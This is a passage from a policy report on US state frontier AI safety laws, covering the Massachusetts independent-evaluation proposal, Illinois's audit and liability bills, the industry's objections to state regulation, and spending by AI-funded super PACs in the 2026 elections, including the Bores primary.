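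Brian Peters, Anthropic's head of North America government affairs, said at an Axios event sponsored by Anthropic that "AI companies should not be grading their own homework" and that government needs the power to "step in and do something about it" (Moberg, 2026, *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist*). The Massachusetts proposal doesn't go that far, because the state couldn't use an evaluator's findings to halt AI development.

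Anthropic also wants a federal law and has proposed a draft. The companies differ over what states should do in the meantime, and over whether a stricter state makes a good federal law more or less likely. The best evidence so far comes from Illinois, where a stricter state raised the proposed national standard: OpenAI added the state's audit requirement to its own blueprint for federal law before the governor had signed it. But OpenAI was willing to accept audits, and it has not been willing to accept evaluations on Massachusetts's terms.

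Anthropic's position could also serve its business. A company with a reputation for caution could win customers through published outside evaluations if its models do well in them.

### The Illinois liability bill

In April 2026 the two companies backed rival bills in Illinois. OpenAI supported Senate Bill (SB) 3444, which would have protected developers from lawsuits over very large disasters. The bill has almost the same title as SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, but would have worked quite differently.

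The Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) would have freed a developer from liability for "critical harms" that the developer did not cause intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a transparency report at release. Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm also had to come through either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a human did it.

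SB 3444 could have given a developer more protection from lawsuits after a larger disaster than after a smaller one. Suppose a model helps someone build a biological weapon that kills 200 people, and the victims' families show that the developer carelessly missed warnings that a competent company would have acted on. Carelessness would not have been enough under the bill, so the families would have had to prove recklessness or intent, or show that the developer had not met the bill's conditions. If the weapon had killed 90 people and harmed nobody else, the protection would not have applied, and the families could have brought an ordinary negligence claim.

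The conditions were easy to meet. A developer needed no new documents for a model that it did not expect to differ materially from one it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to the European Union's requirements or by signing a testing agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had proposed the same two routes to Newsom in 2025.

*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports arguments for and against the bill. OpenAI said the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while keeping the technology available to people and businesses. Cesar Fernandez, who leads Anthropic's work with US state and local governments, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Legal protection can reward companies for adopting safety practices, but Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, said this bill offered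 "near total protection from liability" in return for very little. Anat Lior of Drexel University said the law typically ignores a company's state of mind when an activity is highly dangerous, so a test of intent or recklessness set a very low bar for companies.

In May, OpenAI backed away from part of an Illinois bill it had supported. Miller (2026), in *It's just a bill*, quotes Transformer's account of written testimony in which OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to harmonized standards, and that some people had taken the company's silence on liability as an endorsement.

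Her point about harmonization is believable, because the bill would have accepted compliance with another state's similar framework and would have stopped applying once overlapping federal rules existed. The explanation about silence is weaker, because protection from liability was the bill's main effect and the safety documents were conditions for getting it. The Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee on 22 May without a recorded vote, according to the Illinois General Assembly's bill history, *SB3444* (2026).

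Anthropic had backed a different bill, SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish safety and child protection plans and made them liable for serious harm to children. It was the first version of SB 315, which as enacted deals only with catastrophic risk. OpenAI also endorsed SB 315, which put the two companies on the same side a month after they had backed opposing bills. The main trade groups opposed it. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, lists NetChoice, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress among the opponents. They argued that the bill's audits were premature because certified auditors and agreed methods did not yet exist.

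### Auditing a company and testing a model

The Massachusetts proposal, Section 164 of a large economic development bill (S.3228), would require two outside reviews, a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois and an independent model evaluation at least once every 120 days. The text of these requirements appears in *Senate No. 3224* (Massachusetts Legislature, 2026), an amendment that Senator Rush offered the day before the final vote. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) describes the same two requirements in the bill that passed.

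An auditor in Illinois checks the company's compliance and doesn't have to test any models, although Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes these reviews as "safety audits of frontier AI models".

The Massachusetts amendment would give evaluators access to the developer's most capable models and require them to assess each type of catastrophic risk the models pose, taking the developer's safeguards into account. Evaluators would also have to consider how far the models could automate AI research, and whether that would make other risks greater or harder to monitor.

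Evaluators would then review the developer's risk report, a public document that large developers would have to update at least every 180 days. The evaluators would have to state whether they disagree with any of its claims and whether its redactions were appropriate. They would publish their findings themselves within 30 days of delivering them to the developer, whereas in Illinois the developer publishes the auditor's report.

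An auditor and an evaluator can reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Suppose a company's framework commits it to testing for biological weapons risk with a multiple-choice exam, and treats any score below 60% as safe. The model scores 55%. An auditor confirms that the company ran the exam and applied its threshold correctly, so the company passes. An evaluator gives the model realistic laboratory planning tasks, finds that it can guide a beginner past problems the exam didn't cover, and reports that the company has understated the risk. The company would have to link to that report on its website, but it could keep selling the model.

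### One model through 2028

The Illinois audit duty will apply by 2028, and the Massachusetts rules will too if they become law. The table gives an example timeline for a developer that publishes a risk report on 1 January 2028 and releases a new model on 1 March. It assumes that the developer does everything on the last permitted day and that each 120-day period runs from the start of the previous evaluation.

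| Date in 2028 | Illinois law | Massachusetts text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | | Risk report on existing models |
| 31 January | | First evaluation, due within 30 days of the risk report |
| 1 March: model released | Transparency report with a summary of the developer's own risk assessments | No evaluation needed before release |
| 30 May | | Second evaluation, which must cover the new model |
| 29 June | | Updated risk report, now including the new model |
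| 29 July | | Third evaluation, due within 30 days of the updated report |
| Once, on a date the company chooses | Compliance audit | Compliance audit |
| 26 November | | Fourth evaluation |
| 26 December | | Updated risk report |

Over the year, outsiders would review the company once in Illinois and five times in Massachusetts, where four of the reviews would examine its models. There would be four model evaluations instead of three because a risk report every 180 days triggers its own evaluation, and the 120-day limit then forces another in between. A developer that updated its risk report every 120 days could reduce this to three a year.

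Outside evaluators could see the new model before its release, since their access covers the developer's most capable models. If the January evaluation didn't cover the new model, the next one would have to start within 90 days of the release. An Illinois auditor who visited in February wouldn't look at how the company handled the release until the following year.

Evaluators would visit frequently, but the amendment only partly protects their independence. The developer would choose the evaluator and, unless other funding became available, pay for the work. Payment couldn't depend on the findings, and evaluators would have to disclose to the attorney general any other recent work for the company. But a developer could still replace a strict evaluator with a more lenient one after four months. The amendment offers some remedies, including pooled funding and public ratings of evaluators, but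 it permits the ratings without requiring them, and government funding would need a separate appropriation.

### Would evaluations delay defensive cybersecurity models?

OpenAI argues that the Massachusetts evaluations would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people from the risks lawmakers fear. Donnie Fowler, its head of US state policy, told Ryan that the Illinois audit is like an annual inspection of a car's brake lights and windshield wipers. He said the Massachusetts evaluations would be like taking the engine apart and putting it back together every few months.

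A delay of this kind could do real harm. If a model can find software flaws faster than attackers can, those flaws stay open each week that defenders wait for it. Lehane had complained in July that developers were going through federal cyber tests before the government had finished setting the rules for them. State evaluations would add another set of testers with their own timetable.

But the amendment doesn't require developers to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model. The 120-day period runs whether or not the company has a new model, and the developer in the table could release its model on 1 March without an evaluator's approval. Fowler's comparison also fails, because customers can keep using a model while evaluators test it, whereas nobody can drive a car while its engine is in pieces.

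Outside testing could still delay a release by days or weeks, either because evaluators need help from the same engineers who prepare new models or because a cautious company might wait for a good report. OpenAI's case would be stronger if it could name a defensive model that outside testing had delayed, and say for how long.

Google objects that no testing standards exist yet, which it says leaves both the results and compliance uncertain. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026) reports this objection, relaying The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

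The timetable in the amendment supports Google's position. The duty to hire evaluators could take effect as early as 1 January 2027, but the attorney general would have a year after the act takes effect to publish standards for who qualifies as an evaluator. Those standards would not cover the methods evaluators use, so two competent evaluators could test the same model differently and reach different conclusions.

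Compliance is less uncertain than Google suggests, because an evaluation has no pass mark. A developer complies by hiring an independent evaluator, giving it access, answering its questions and linking to the result. A bad report would embarrass the company and might help someone suing it, but it would not in itself break the law.

A shortage of evaluators may be the bigger practical problem. If five to eight companies count as large frontier developers, as Brookings estimated for California's law, three or four evaluations each would total 15 to 32 a year. The amendment lets a developer divide the work among specialists in different risks, which would help small organizations take part but wouldn't reduce the total work.

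OpenAI asked Massachusetts to copy Illinois instead. On 18 and 19 August, it wrote to the negotiators and to Senator Barry Finegold, who sponsored the AI provisions. It afterwards said it wanted the federal government to handle independent assessments. Three weeks later it endorsed California's bill on independent assessors, so it accepts some state role in this area. Anthropic's Fernandez has called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country".

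### What has to happen by 5 January

The AI provisions are not yet law, and they could fail for reasons unrelated to AI. The House passed its version of the economic development bill by 148 votes to 2 on 8 July, without any frontier AI rules. The Senate version, passed on 24 July, also included a disputed change to a voter-approved tax rebate law, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026).

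Since 30 July a conference committee of three senators and three representatives has been trying to agree on a single text. Finegold, one of the senators, told the Axios event that states should not really be pursuing AI legislation, "but the federal government is not doing anything". Governor Maura Healey would also have to approve the result. She left AI safeguards out of her original proposal and is trying to attract AI companies to the state.

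*Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn 2026) reports that talks were still stuck on 3 December. Of two negotiators, Representative Aaron Michlewitz said lawmakers might not finish all 12 of the bills then in conference, while Senator Michael Rodrigues was optimistic. The session ends on 5 January 2027. Unfinished bills do not carry over, so if the two chambers miss that date, supporters will have to start again with a new bill.

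Similar rules that Representative Cusack of Braintree had proposed in the Massachusetts House could serve as a compromise. His *Amendment #166 to H5562* required evaluations every 180 days, the same interval as the risk reports, and delayed them until July 2027. This schedule would reduce the burden on developers and give the attorney general more time to set standards. OpenAI would probably still object, because the state would still require tests of the models themselves.

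### Where each company stands

The table covers the three measures that divided developers or their trade groups in 2026. Meta and Google have ties to the Chamber of Progress, which opposed SB 315, but a trade group's members may not all share its position. A company marked "No position found" may still have had a view or lobbied.

| Company | SB 315 (Illinois audits) | SB 3444 (Illinois liability protection) | Massachusetts model evaluations |
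|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Supported | Opposed | Supports |
| OpenAI | Supported | Supported the bill in April 2026; disowned its liability protection in May | Opposes; wants Massachusetts to copy Illinois |
| Google | No position found | No position found | Opposes; says testing standards don't exist |
| Meta | No position found | No position found | No position found |
| Microsoft | No position found | No position found | No position found |
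| xAI | No position found | No position found | No position found |

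## What objections does industry raise against state regulation, and do they hold?

Trade groups and their allies make five main arguments against state frontier laws: a patchwork of state rules raises costs, the laws cover small firms, states lack the expertise, one large state ends up governing the nation, and the rules help China. All five have some truth in them, but they apply better to other kinds of state AI law, or to stricter frontier bills that never passed, than to the three frontier acts states have enacted. Critics on the other side worry that these acts require little more than developers were already doing.

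### A patchwork raises costs

Industry argues that the country needs a single national rule because AI companies sell the same product in every state. If every state writes its own rules, the argument goes, a company has to track and satisfy all of them, and much of that work makes nobody safer. On 1 December, Megan Stokes, state policy director of the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026), warned of "unnecessary compliance burdens, legal uncertainty, and barriers to innovation". In Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025), Oliver Roberts, a lawyer who teaches at Washington University in St. Louis, had predicted that companies could face 50 different safety standards, each with its own reporting requirements and agencies.

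People who make this argument usually cite alarming totals of state bills. In 2025 OpenAI asked for relief from "781 and counting." The White House's David Sacks later cited 1,200 and described fifty states going in fifty directions, according to Hayden's *Patchwork or Consensus?* (2026), a memo for the Institute for Family Studies. Engine, a group that lobbies for startups, puts the 2026 total above 1,500 in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026).

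Most of those bills never become law, and few concern frontier models. The totals also depend heavily on which bills are counted. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts every bill related to AI. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) cites a count of bills aimed at the private sector, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) counts only bills that could affect private AI companies. For enacted laws, Hayden separates rules for companies from budget items, school programs and deepfake crimes, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) covers the first half of this year.

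| Item counted | Period | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI-related bills | 2026 sessions | More than 1,500 | Engine |
| All AI-related bills | 2025 | 1,208 | MultiState |
| Bills aimed at the private sector | 2025 | 589 | IAPP |
| Bills that could affect private AI companies | 2025 | 210 | Future of Privacy Forum |
| All AI laws enacted | 2025 | 144 | MultiState |
| All AI laws enacted | 2026, to 1 July | 109 | Brennen |
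| Laws with duties for AI developers or deployers | 2023–2025 | 33, in 12 states | Hayden |
| Laws with implications for private developers and deployers | 2023–2025 | 27, in 14 states | Future of Privacy Forum |
| Full frontier safety laws | To December 2026 | 3 | California, New York and Illinois |

Frontier and foundation models made up 2.9% of the bills in the Future of Privacy Forum's 2025 breakdown. In 2026 Connecticut enacted whistleblower protections for frontier developers' employees, but Brennen notes that the law left out risk assessments, incident reports and audits. Opponents' lists of bad state AI policies are mostly about subjects other than frontier AI. The American Consumer Institute's *The AI Terrible Ten* lists what it considers the worst state AI policies of 2025 in ten categories, and New York's RAISE Act is the only frontier law on the list. The others include a robot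 tax, algorithmic pricing rules and a ban on AI in mental health care.

The patchwork argument is much stronger for chatbot laws than for frontier laws. Engine counted close to 100 chatbot bills across 34 states in 2026. At least a dozen became law, and these laws differ in important ways. Oregon lets individuals sue, while Tennessee made it a felony to knowingly train AI to do certain things, including simulating human conversation, and allows damages of $150,000. Complying with both is a real problem for a company with users in both states, but removing the frontier laws would not solve it.

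Differences between state laws do the most damage when obeying one law means breaking another. The three frontier acts don't appear to conflict in this way anywhere. They mostly repeat each other, and where they differ, a company can usually satisfy all three by following the strictest.

Industry complaints about differences between state laws can quickly go out of date. CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), written before New York amended its bill, listed five main differences between that bill and California's law. New York's amendments have since removed or narrowed three of them, and a fourth, California's planned public computing cluster, imposes no requirements on developers. Of the five, only the deadline for reporting incidents still requires developers to act differently in the two states.

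A rule that the US Commerce Department proposed under President Biden offers a useful benchmark for how much work the repetition creates. It would have required developers of advanced models to report to the government every quarter. The department expected this to take 5,000 hours a year across as many as 15 companies, according to *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025). That is about 333 hours per company, or two months of one employee's time. The US Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and CCIA all said the estimate was far too low.

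They may be right, since official paperwork estimates are often too high or too low. Rinehart asked three AI models to estimate the first-year hours and got between 280 and 1,140. He also cites a guess by the head of a crypto payments company that a firm might spend $570,000 to $815,500 a year. Even if the highest figure is correct and a developer pays it separately for each of the three states, the total would be about $2.4 million a year. That is about half a percent of revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold, and a negligible share for the largest developers.

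The federal rule covered only reports, so none of these figures includes an outside audit, which matters in Illinois. They are still a better guide than the billion-dollar estimates in this debate. Rinehart's largest totals are for California privacy rules that could apply to more than 52,000 businesses. His *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill* (2025) estimates $2 million to $6 million per firm over a decade, but for a bill on automated decisions in ordinary business.

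The objection to a patchwork of state laws is stronger when applied to laws that don't exist yet. CSIS describes a Michigan bill, HB 4668, that would cover any developer that spent more than $5 million on computing for a model and more than $100 million on computing for its models over the previous 12 months. A mid-sized lab could fall under that law and none of the others. The bill would also require outside checks but let developers decide whether and how to report incidents. CSIS considers it far from passage. If several states took the approach of Michigan or Massachusetts, each with its own definitions, companies would have a much stronger complaint than they do now.

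### Small firms get caught

Industry argues that regulation burdens small firms most and so protects the largest from competition, because a safety document takes about as much effort at a company with 50 employees as at one with 50,000. This is a sound point about regulation in general, but it applies to these laws only if they cover small firms.

Applying the two thresholds to four imaginary firms shows who is covered:

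| Firm | Largest model it has trained | Revenue last year | Duties under the three acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup selling a legal assistant built on another company's model | None | $20 million | None |
| Established company with a mid-sized model | 5 × 10^25 operations | $2 billion | None |
| Well-funded new lab | 2 × 10^26 operations | $50 million | Short transparency reports and incident reports |
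| The same lab two years later | 2 × 10^26 operations | $600 million | All the duties of a large frontier developer |

The new lab is the only small firm in the table with any obligations, and it is small only by revenue. The Secure AI Project, a safety group that co-sponsored SB 53, pointed out that training on this scale costs "hundreds of millions or billions of dollars" in a letter reprinted in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025). The group also wrote that the bill "would impose no burden on smaller companies", which is a slight overstatement because the new lab would have to write a few pages about each model.

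Engine, a startup advocacy group, makes a more careful version of this objection. It accepts that the frontier laws target large models but argues that they still affect "the startups that build on top of them". The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) likewise tells clients that SB 53 is mainly about large developers, then discusses downstream businesses that use AI for tasks such as underwriting and fraud prevention.

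Engine doesn't explain how the burden would reach developers' customers. A developer might raise its prices, restrict what customers can do with a model, or ask them for information it needs for its own risk assessments. Higher prices shouldn't hurt much. If a developer with $500 million in revenue passed on the entire $2.4 million from the calculation above, its customers would pay about half a percent more. Restrictions could matter more to particular firms, such as a security startup whose supplier blocks requests about software flaws. But the large developers already set such terms before any state required them to publish a framework, so it would be hard to attribute a given restriction to the law.

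Other industry groups still object, as they did to Wiener in 2025, that the laws leave out small firms. CCIA complains that California and New York "inappropriately focus on large developers". Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law* reports that the Chamber of Progress has warned that thresholds based on computing cost could cover harmless systems and miss small, dangerous ones. This criticism is stronger than the claim about burdens on startups, but lawmakers can't satisfy both, because lowering the thresholds to cover a small but dangerous model would also bring in the companies Engine wants to protect.

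### States lack the expertise

Judging catastrophic risks can require specialists and classified information that states mostly lack, as Lehane has argued on OpenAI's behalf since 2025. Roberts likewise called states "ill-equipped" to regulate a technology tied to national security. Both conclude that Washington should do the work.

State enforcement teams are small. California's Department of Justice expected to need eight people (lawyers, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries) and about $2 million a year to enforce an earlier version of SB 53, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025). The department said it couldn't take on the work without new money. Lawmakers later moved incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services. That agency has 1,914 positions and a $3 billion budget for 2026–27, according to California Senate Budget Subcommittee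 No. 5, but it also handles earthquakes, disaster recovery and a large portfolio of grants.

But the three acts require state officials to receive reports, check that a company has published what it must, and sue if it breaks its own rules or lies about them. They don't require officials to test whether a model could help build a weapon. State attorneys general routinely do similar work in other industries. Interpreting incident reports takes some technical knowledge, but California has more expertise to draw on than its critics imply, because the Office of Emergency Services also oversees the state's cybersecurity center and its threat assessment system.

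Some cases would be hard for a state to handle. If a company promised in its framework to block help with nerve agents, and the state suspected that the safeguards didn't work, proving it could require tests that no attorney general's office can run safely. The objection is also stronger against the Massachusetts proposal, although even there private evaluators would do the testing.

By mid-2026, CAISI had testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but not Meta, according to CSIS. These agreements are voluntary, so federal expertise is applied only to companies that agree to it. The argument from expertise supports giving CAISI the job of testing models and the legal powers to do it, but it doesn't show that states should stop requiring companies to publish documents in the meantime.

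### One state ends up governing the nation

Frazier and Thierer, in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, accuse legislators in California, Colorado, Illinois and New York of trying to "impose their will on the rest of the country". Roberts makes the same point about California alone. A developer won't build a separate model for each state, so it follows the strictest large state everywhere. People in Texas and Florida then live under rules written by legislators they can't vote out.

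The objection that one large state can in effect set national rules is largely right on the facts, and supporters of state laws say so themselves. Brookings' *Can California fill the federal void on frontier AI regulation?* counted it as an advantage that California is home to major developers and produces 14.5% of US GDP, because a state law there might largely serve as a national standard. OpenAI's "reverse federalism" also depends on state laws having national reach. Engine, which is critical of these laws, thinks the template they share "may suit the largest developers but should worry everyone else".

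Whether a state law is unfair to other states depends on which of its effects reach them. When California makes a company publish a safety framework, Texans can read it too and lose nothing. But if Newsom had signed SB 1047, which would have banned the release of risky models, a decision made under California law could have kept a model from the whole country. The objection was a good one against that bill, and would be again against any law that let a state halt releases.

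The people of a state also have a stake in models built elsewhere. An engineered virus could spread to California from any other state, and Californians have no vote in the states where other developers might set up. This is an argument for national rules, and most supporters of the state laws would agree. But until Congress writes those rules, each state's decision to regulate or not will affect people in the others. Congress, where every state is represented, can also overrule California whenever it has the votes. It is up to the courts to decide whether the Constitution already limits California's reach.

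Another reply, from Hayden, is that state AI laws reflect a broad American consensus. That is true of deepfakes, where 38 states have passed laws, but not of frontier models, and Frazier and Thierer are right on this point. Brennen describes frontier laws as something "blue states" are doing, and all three that have passed come from states with Democratic governors.

### State rules help China

The competition argument is that state laws could cost the United States its lead over China, because that lead is thin and the laws slow American developers while Chinese developers don't have to follow them. OpenAI told the Trump administration in 2025 that state laws risked "undermining America's leadership position", and Roberts named DeepSeek and Manus as the Chinese systems closing the gap. CCIA's Stokes also cited American leadership when she called for a national approach.

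The first premise is well supported. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) finds that China appears to have nearly erased any US lead, so a delay of a few months could matter.

The second objection has much less support. When CCIA announced its latest report on state laws, eleven months after SB 53 took effect, it named no model that the law had delayed. None of the three acts requires developers to wait for government approval before releasing a model. Even a few thousand hours of paperwork would be hard to detect in the schedule of a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run.

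Chinese developers do mostly escape state regulation, at least for now. The three models that Epoch AI placed above 10^26 operations in May 2026 were all American. New York's RAISE Act would apply on paper to a Chinese model over the threshold that operated in the state, but collecting a fine from a company in Hangzhou would be difficult. An early version of the act also covered distilled models, which learn from the outputs of larger ones, but New York eventually dropped that provision. CSIS thinks that concern about DeepSeek probably explains why it was included. It reads Michigan's $5 million threshold as another attempt to reach DeepSeek, whose R1 model reportedly cost about $6 million.

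The argument about competition with China applies equally to a federal law, because any handicap from publishing a safety framework would be the same whether California or Congress required it. Someone who opposes all regulation can make the argument consistently. OpenAI can't easily do so, because it now asks Congress for mandatory national rules with the same core duties. A company in that position can object only to the extra cost of filing in several states, which is small and is already part of the patchwork objection.

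State laws might even help the US compete with China a little, because the frameworks they require must cover the security of model weights. A stolen copy of a leading model would help a Chinese competitor more than New York's incident-reporting requirements would.

### The laws cost little because they change little

If compliance is so cheap, the laws may not do much. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that a developer whose system cards already contain the required information would count as complying with SB 53's rules on transparency reports. The bill's sponsors promoted its demands as "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". CSIS calls the most widely accepted measures a "minimum common denominator" and doubts that they are enough.

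This criticism is probably correct for the most careful companies, which wrote frameworks before the law required them and would go on writing them if the law disappeared. But the industry as a whole was not keeping its promises very well. CSIS cites a 2025 index from the Future of Life Institute, a safety group, in which only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. It also cites a tracker of the safety commitments that leading AI companies signed in Seoul in 2024, in which Anthropic got a B-minus and the other leading labs got a C or worse. A law that makes common promises binding should have some effect on the companies that were breaking them.

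In California, a developer now risks a fine as well as bad press if it ignores its own framework or makes a false statement about catastrophic risk. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, usually favors light regulation, but its *Regulating the Frontier* (John Bailey, 2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

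The value of a published commitment depends on whether anyone checks that the company keeps it. A state with a handful of enforcement staff will struggle to find out that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, unless an employee reports it. Illinois's audits should help from 2028. CCIA, a trade group, argued in 2025 that mandatory audits would "create inflexible compliance costs without increasing safety", but audits are the part of these laws most likely to reveal whether companies do what they have published. Audits will also cost more than the paperwork, so they involve a real trade-off between cost and safety, unlike most of what the states now require. Nobody will have good figures on either until the first audits are finished.

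## How much has the industry spent on elections over state AI law, and with what result?

AI-funded political committees spent about $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White and cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The total covers two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants a national framework that overrides state AI laws, while Public First backs candidates who support regulation. Neither gained much from its spending. A candidate neither had backed won the most expensive race, and there is little sign that the spending changed state law.

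### How a super PAC works

Super PACs must spend their money independently of the candidates they support. The Congressional Research Service (2023) traces their freedom to raise unlimited sums to two court rulings. *Citizens United* (2010) let corporations pay for independent election ads, and *SpeechNow* allowed unlimited donations to groups that run them. Companies can give to super PACs, but federal contractors, national banks and foreign nationals can't, according to the Federal Election Commission's guidance, *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*. The guidance still allows a contractor's executives and employees to give their own money.

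Both AI networks have a lead super PAC, a separate arm for each party, and an affiliated nonprofit. The arms let a network present itself to Democrats in Manhattan and Republicans in Texas under different names. The nonprofits don't have to disclose their donors, and Citation Needed, White's site, says passing money through these layers obscures its source.

### Company money and personal money

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and received $50.3 million by the end of that year, according to its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026). Almost all of it came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an OpenAI investor, and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, but OpenAI itself gave nothing.

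The network raised another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026 and announced a total of more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Federal filings show that its lead committee had raised about $75 million by 30 June, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). The announced total also counts affiliated groups and may include money promised but not yet received.

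In November 2025, former members of Congress Chris Stewart, a Republican, and Brad Carson, a Democrat, founded Public First Action, the nonprofit in the other network. The group said it had raised over $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

| Donor | Whose money | Recipient | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
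| Andreessen Horowitz | The firm's, attributed equally to founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Leading the Future | $25 million | August 2025 |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Their own | Leading the Future | $12.5 million each | September 2025 |
| Perplexity, an AI search company | The company's | Leading the Future | $100,000 | August 2025 |
| Anthropic | The company's | Public First Action, not for use in elections | $40 million in two gifts | February and July 2026 |
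| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | His own | Public First super PAC | $1 million | May 2026 |
| Five other Anthropic employees | Their own | Public First super PAC | More than $2 million | In filings to 30 June 2026 |

The table doesn't include later gifts to Leading the Future. By November, Andreessen and Horowitz had given $25 million each, Stan reports.

Anthropic barred the use of its first donation to influence federal elections, although reporters had widely assumed that it was paying for election ads. The company disclosed the restriction in April 2026, only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on donations from government contractors, according to the publication's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. When it gave again in July, Anthropic (2026) said that neither donation could be used in any federal, state or local race.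 The company said it wanted to support public education and raise the profile of the policy debate.

Despite the restriction, Anthropic's money can still help with elections indirectly. A nonprofit of this kind can't make election work its primary activity, which usually means keeping it under half of spending, according to Transformer. If Public First Action spent Anthropic's $40 million on public education, it could spend almost as much of other donors' money on elections. Public education can also be hard to distinguish from election work. The group ran an ad saying that New Jersey needed leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer and asking people to call him about AI safeguards. Because the ad didn't tell anyone how to vote, it didn't necessarily count as political activity.

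Meta's own committees have spent far less. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an online tracker, put their spending at $1.9 million by 22 June, against $26.3 million for Leading the Future and $18.9 million for Public First. Innovation Council Action, a newer group that opposes regulation, has pledged around $100 million, according to The Next Web (2026).

### The fight over Alex Bores

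Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, ran in the 2026 Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future named him as its first target in November 2025. He was far from the front-runner then, and the attack boosted his campaign, according to *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025).

By mid-February, Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million against Bores, and Public First's Democratic arm responded with $450,000 to support him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Stan's final figures are more than $8.1 million spent against him and about $15 million for him, roughly $23 million in all.

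Other estimates differ. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the two networks' combined spending on Bores at $21.3 million. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives a higher total because it attributes $19 million to pro-safety committees. Its headline is misleading about who paid, since Anthropic had barred the use of its donation in elections and the large gifts linked to OpenAI came from its president and investors.

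The day before the vote, Piper (2026) argued in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that the attack on Bores had backfired. On 23 June, Bores lost to another state assemblyman, Micah Lasher, who received 39% of the vote.

Leading the Future's ads may not have caused Bores's defeat. His supporters outspent the network by almost two to one, so he should have won if AI money had decided the race. Lasher was also the favorite, had $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and might well have won if neither network had spent anything.

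The result also doesn't show whether voters supported the RAISE Act. Lasher had sponsored it too and campaigned on AI safety, so people voting on that issue had little reason to prefer either candidate. AI may not have been on many voters' minds anyway. Rogelberg cites a national Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI ranked 29th in importance out of 39 issues. A close race between a sponsor of a frontier law and an opponent of one would have been a better test.

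The race shows other politicians that leading on AI regulation can bring an $8 million campaign against them, and perhaps a larger one in their favor. Adam Kovacevich, who founded the Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that the committees are partly "sending a signal to other politicians". Before the vote, White made a similar point in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), saying that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law.

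### The November midterms

AI committees were much more cautious after the primaries. The two main networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, but by late October only 5% of AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, Sledge found. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, according to Stan.

Backing safe candidates can earn a committee some goodwill, but it makes win rates almost meaningless. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this with Fairshake, the crypto industry super PAC that AI committees took as their model. Fairshake boasted of winning about 92% of its races. It won all 74 in which its candidate was a favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

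The table lists the competitive races with AI money that had been called by 4 November. The amounts come from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). The table leaves out crypto money, which made up most of the $250 million in that title.

| Race | AI committee and its position | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future network, for Darline Graham (R) | Nearly $4.1 million | Graham lost |
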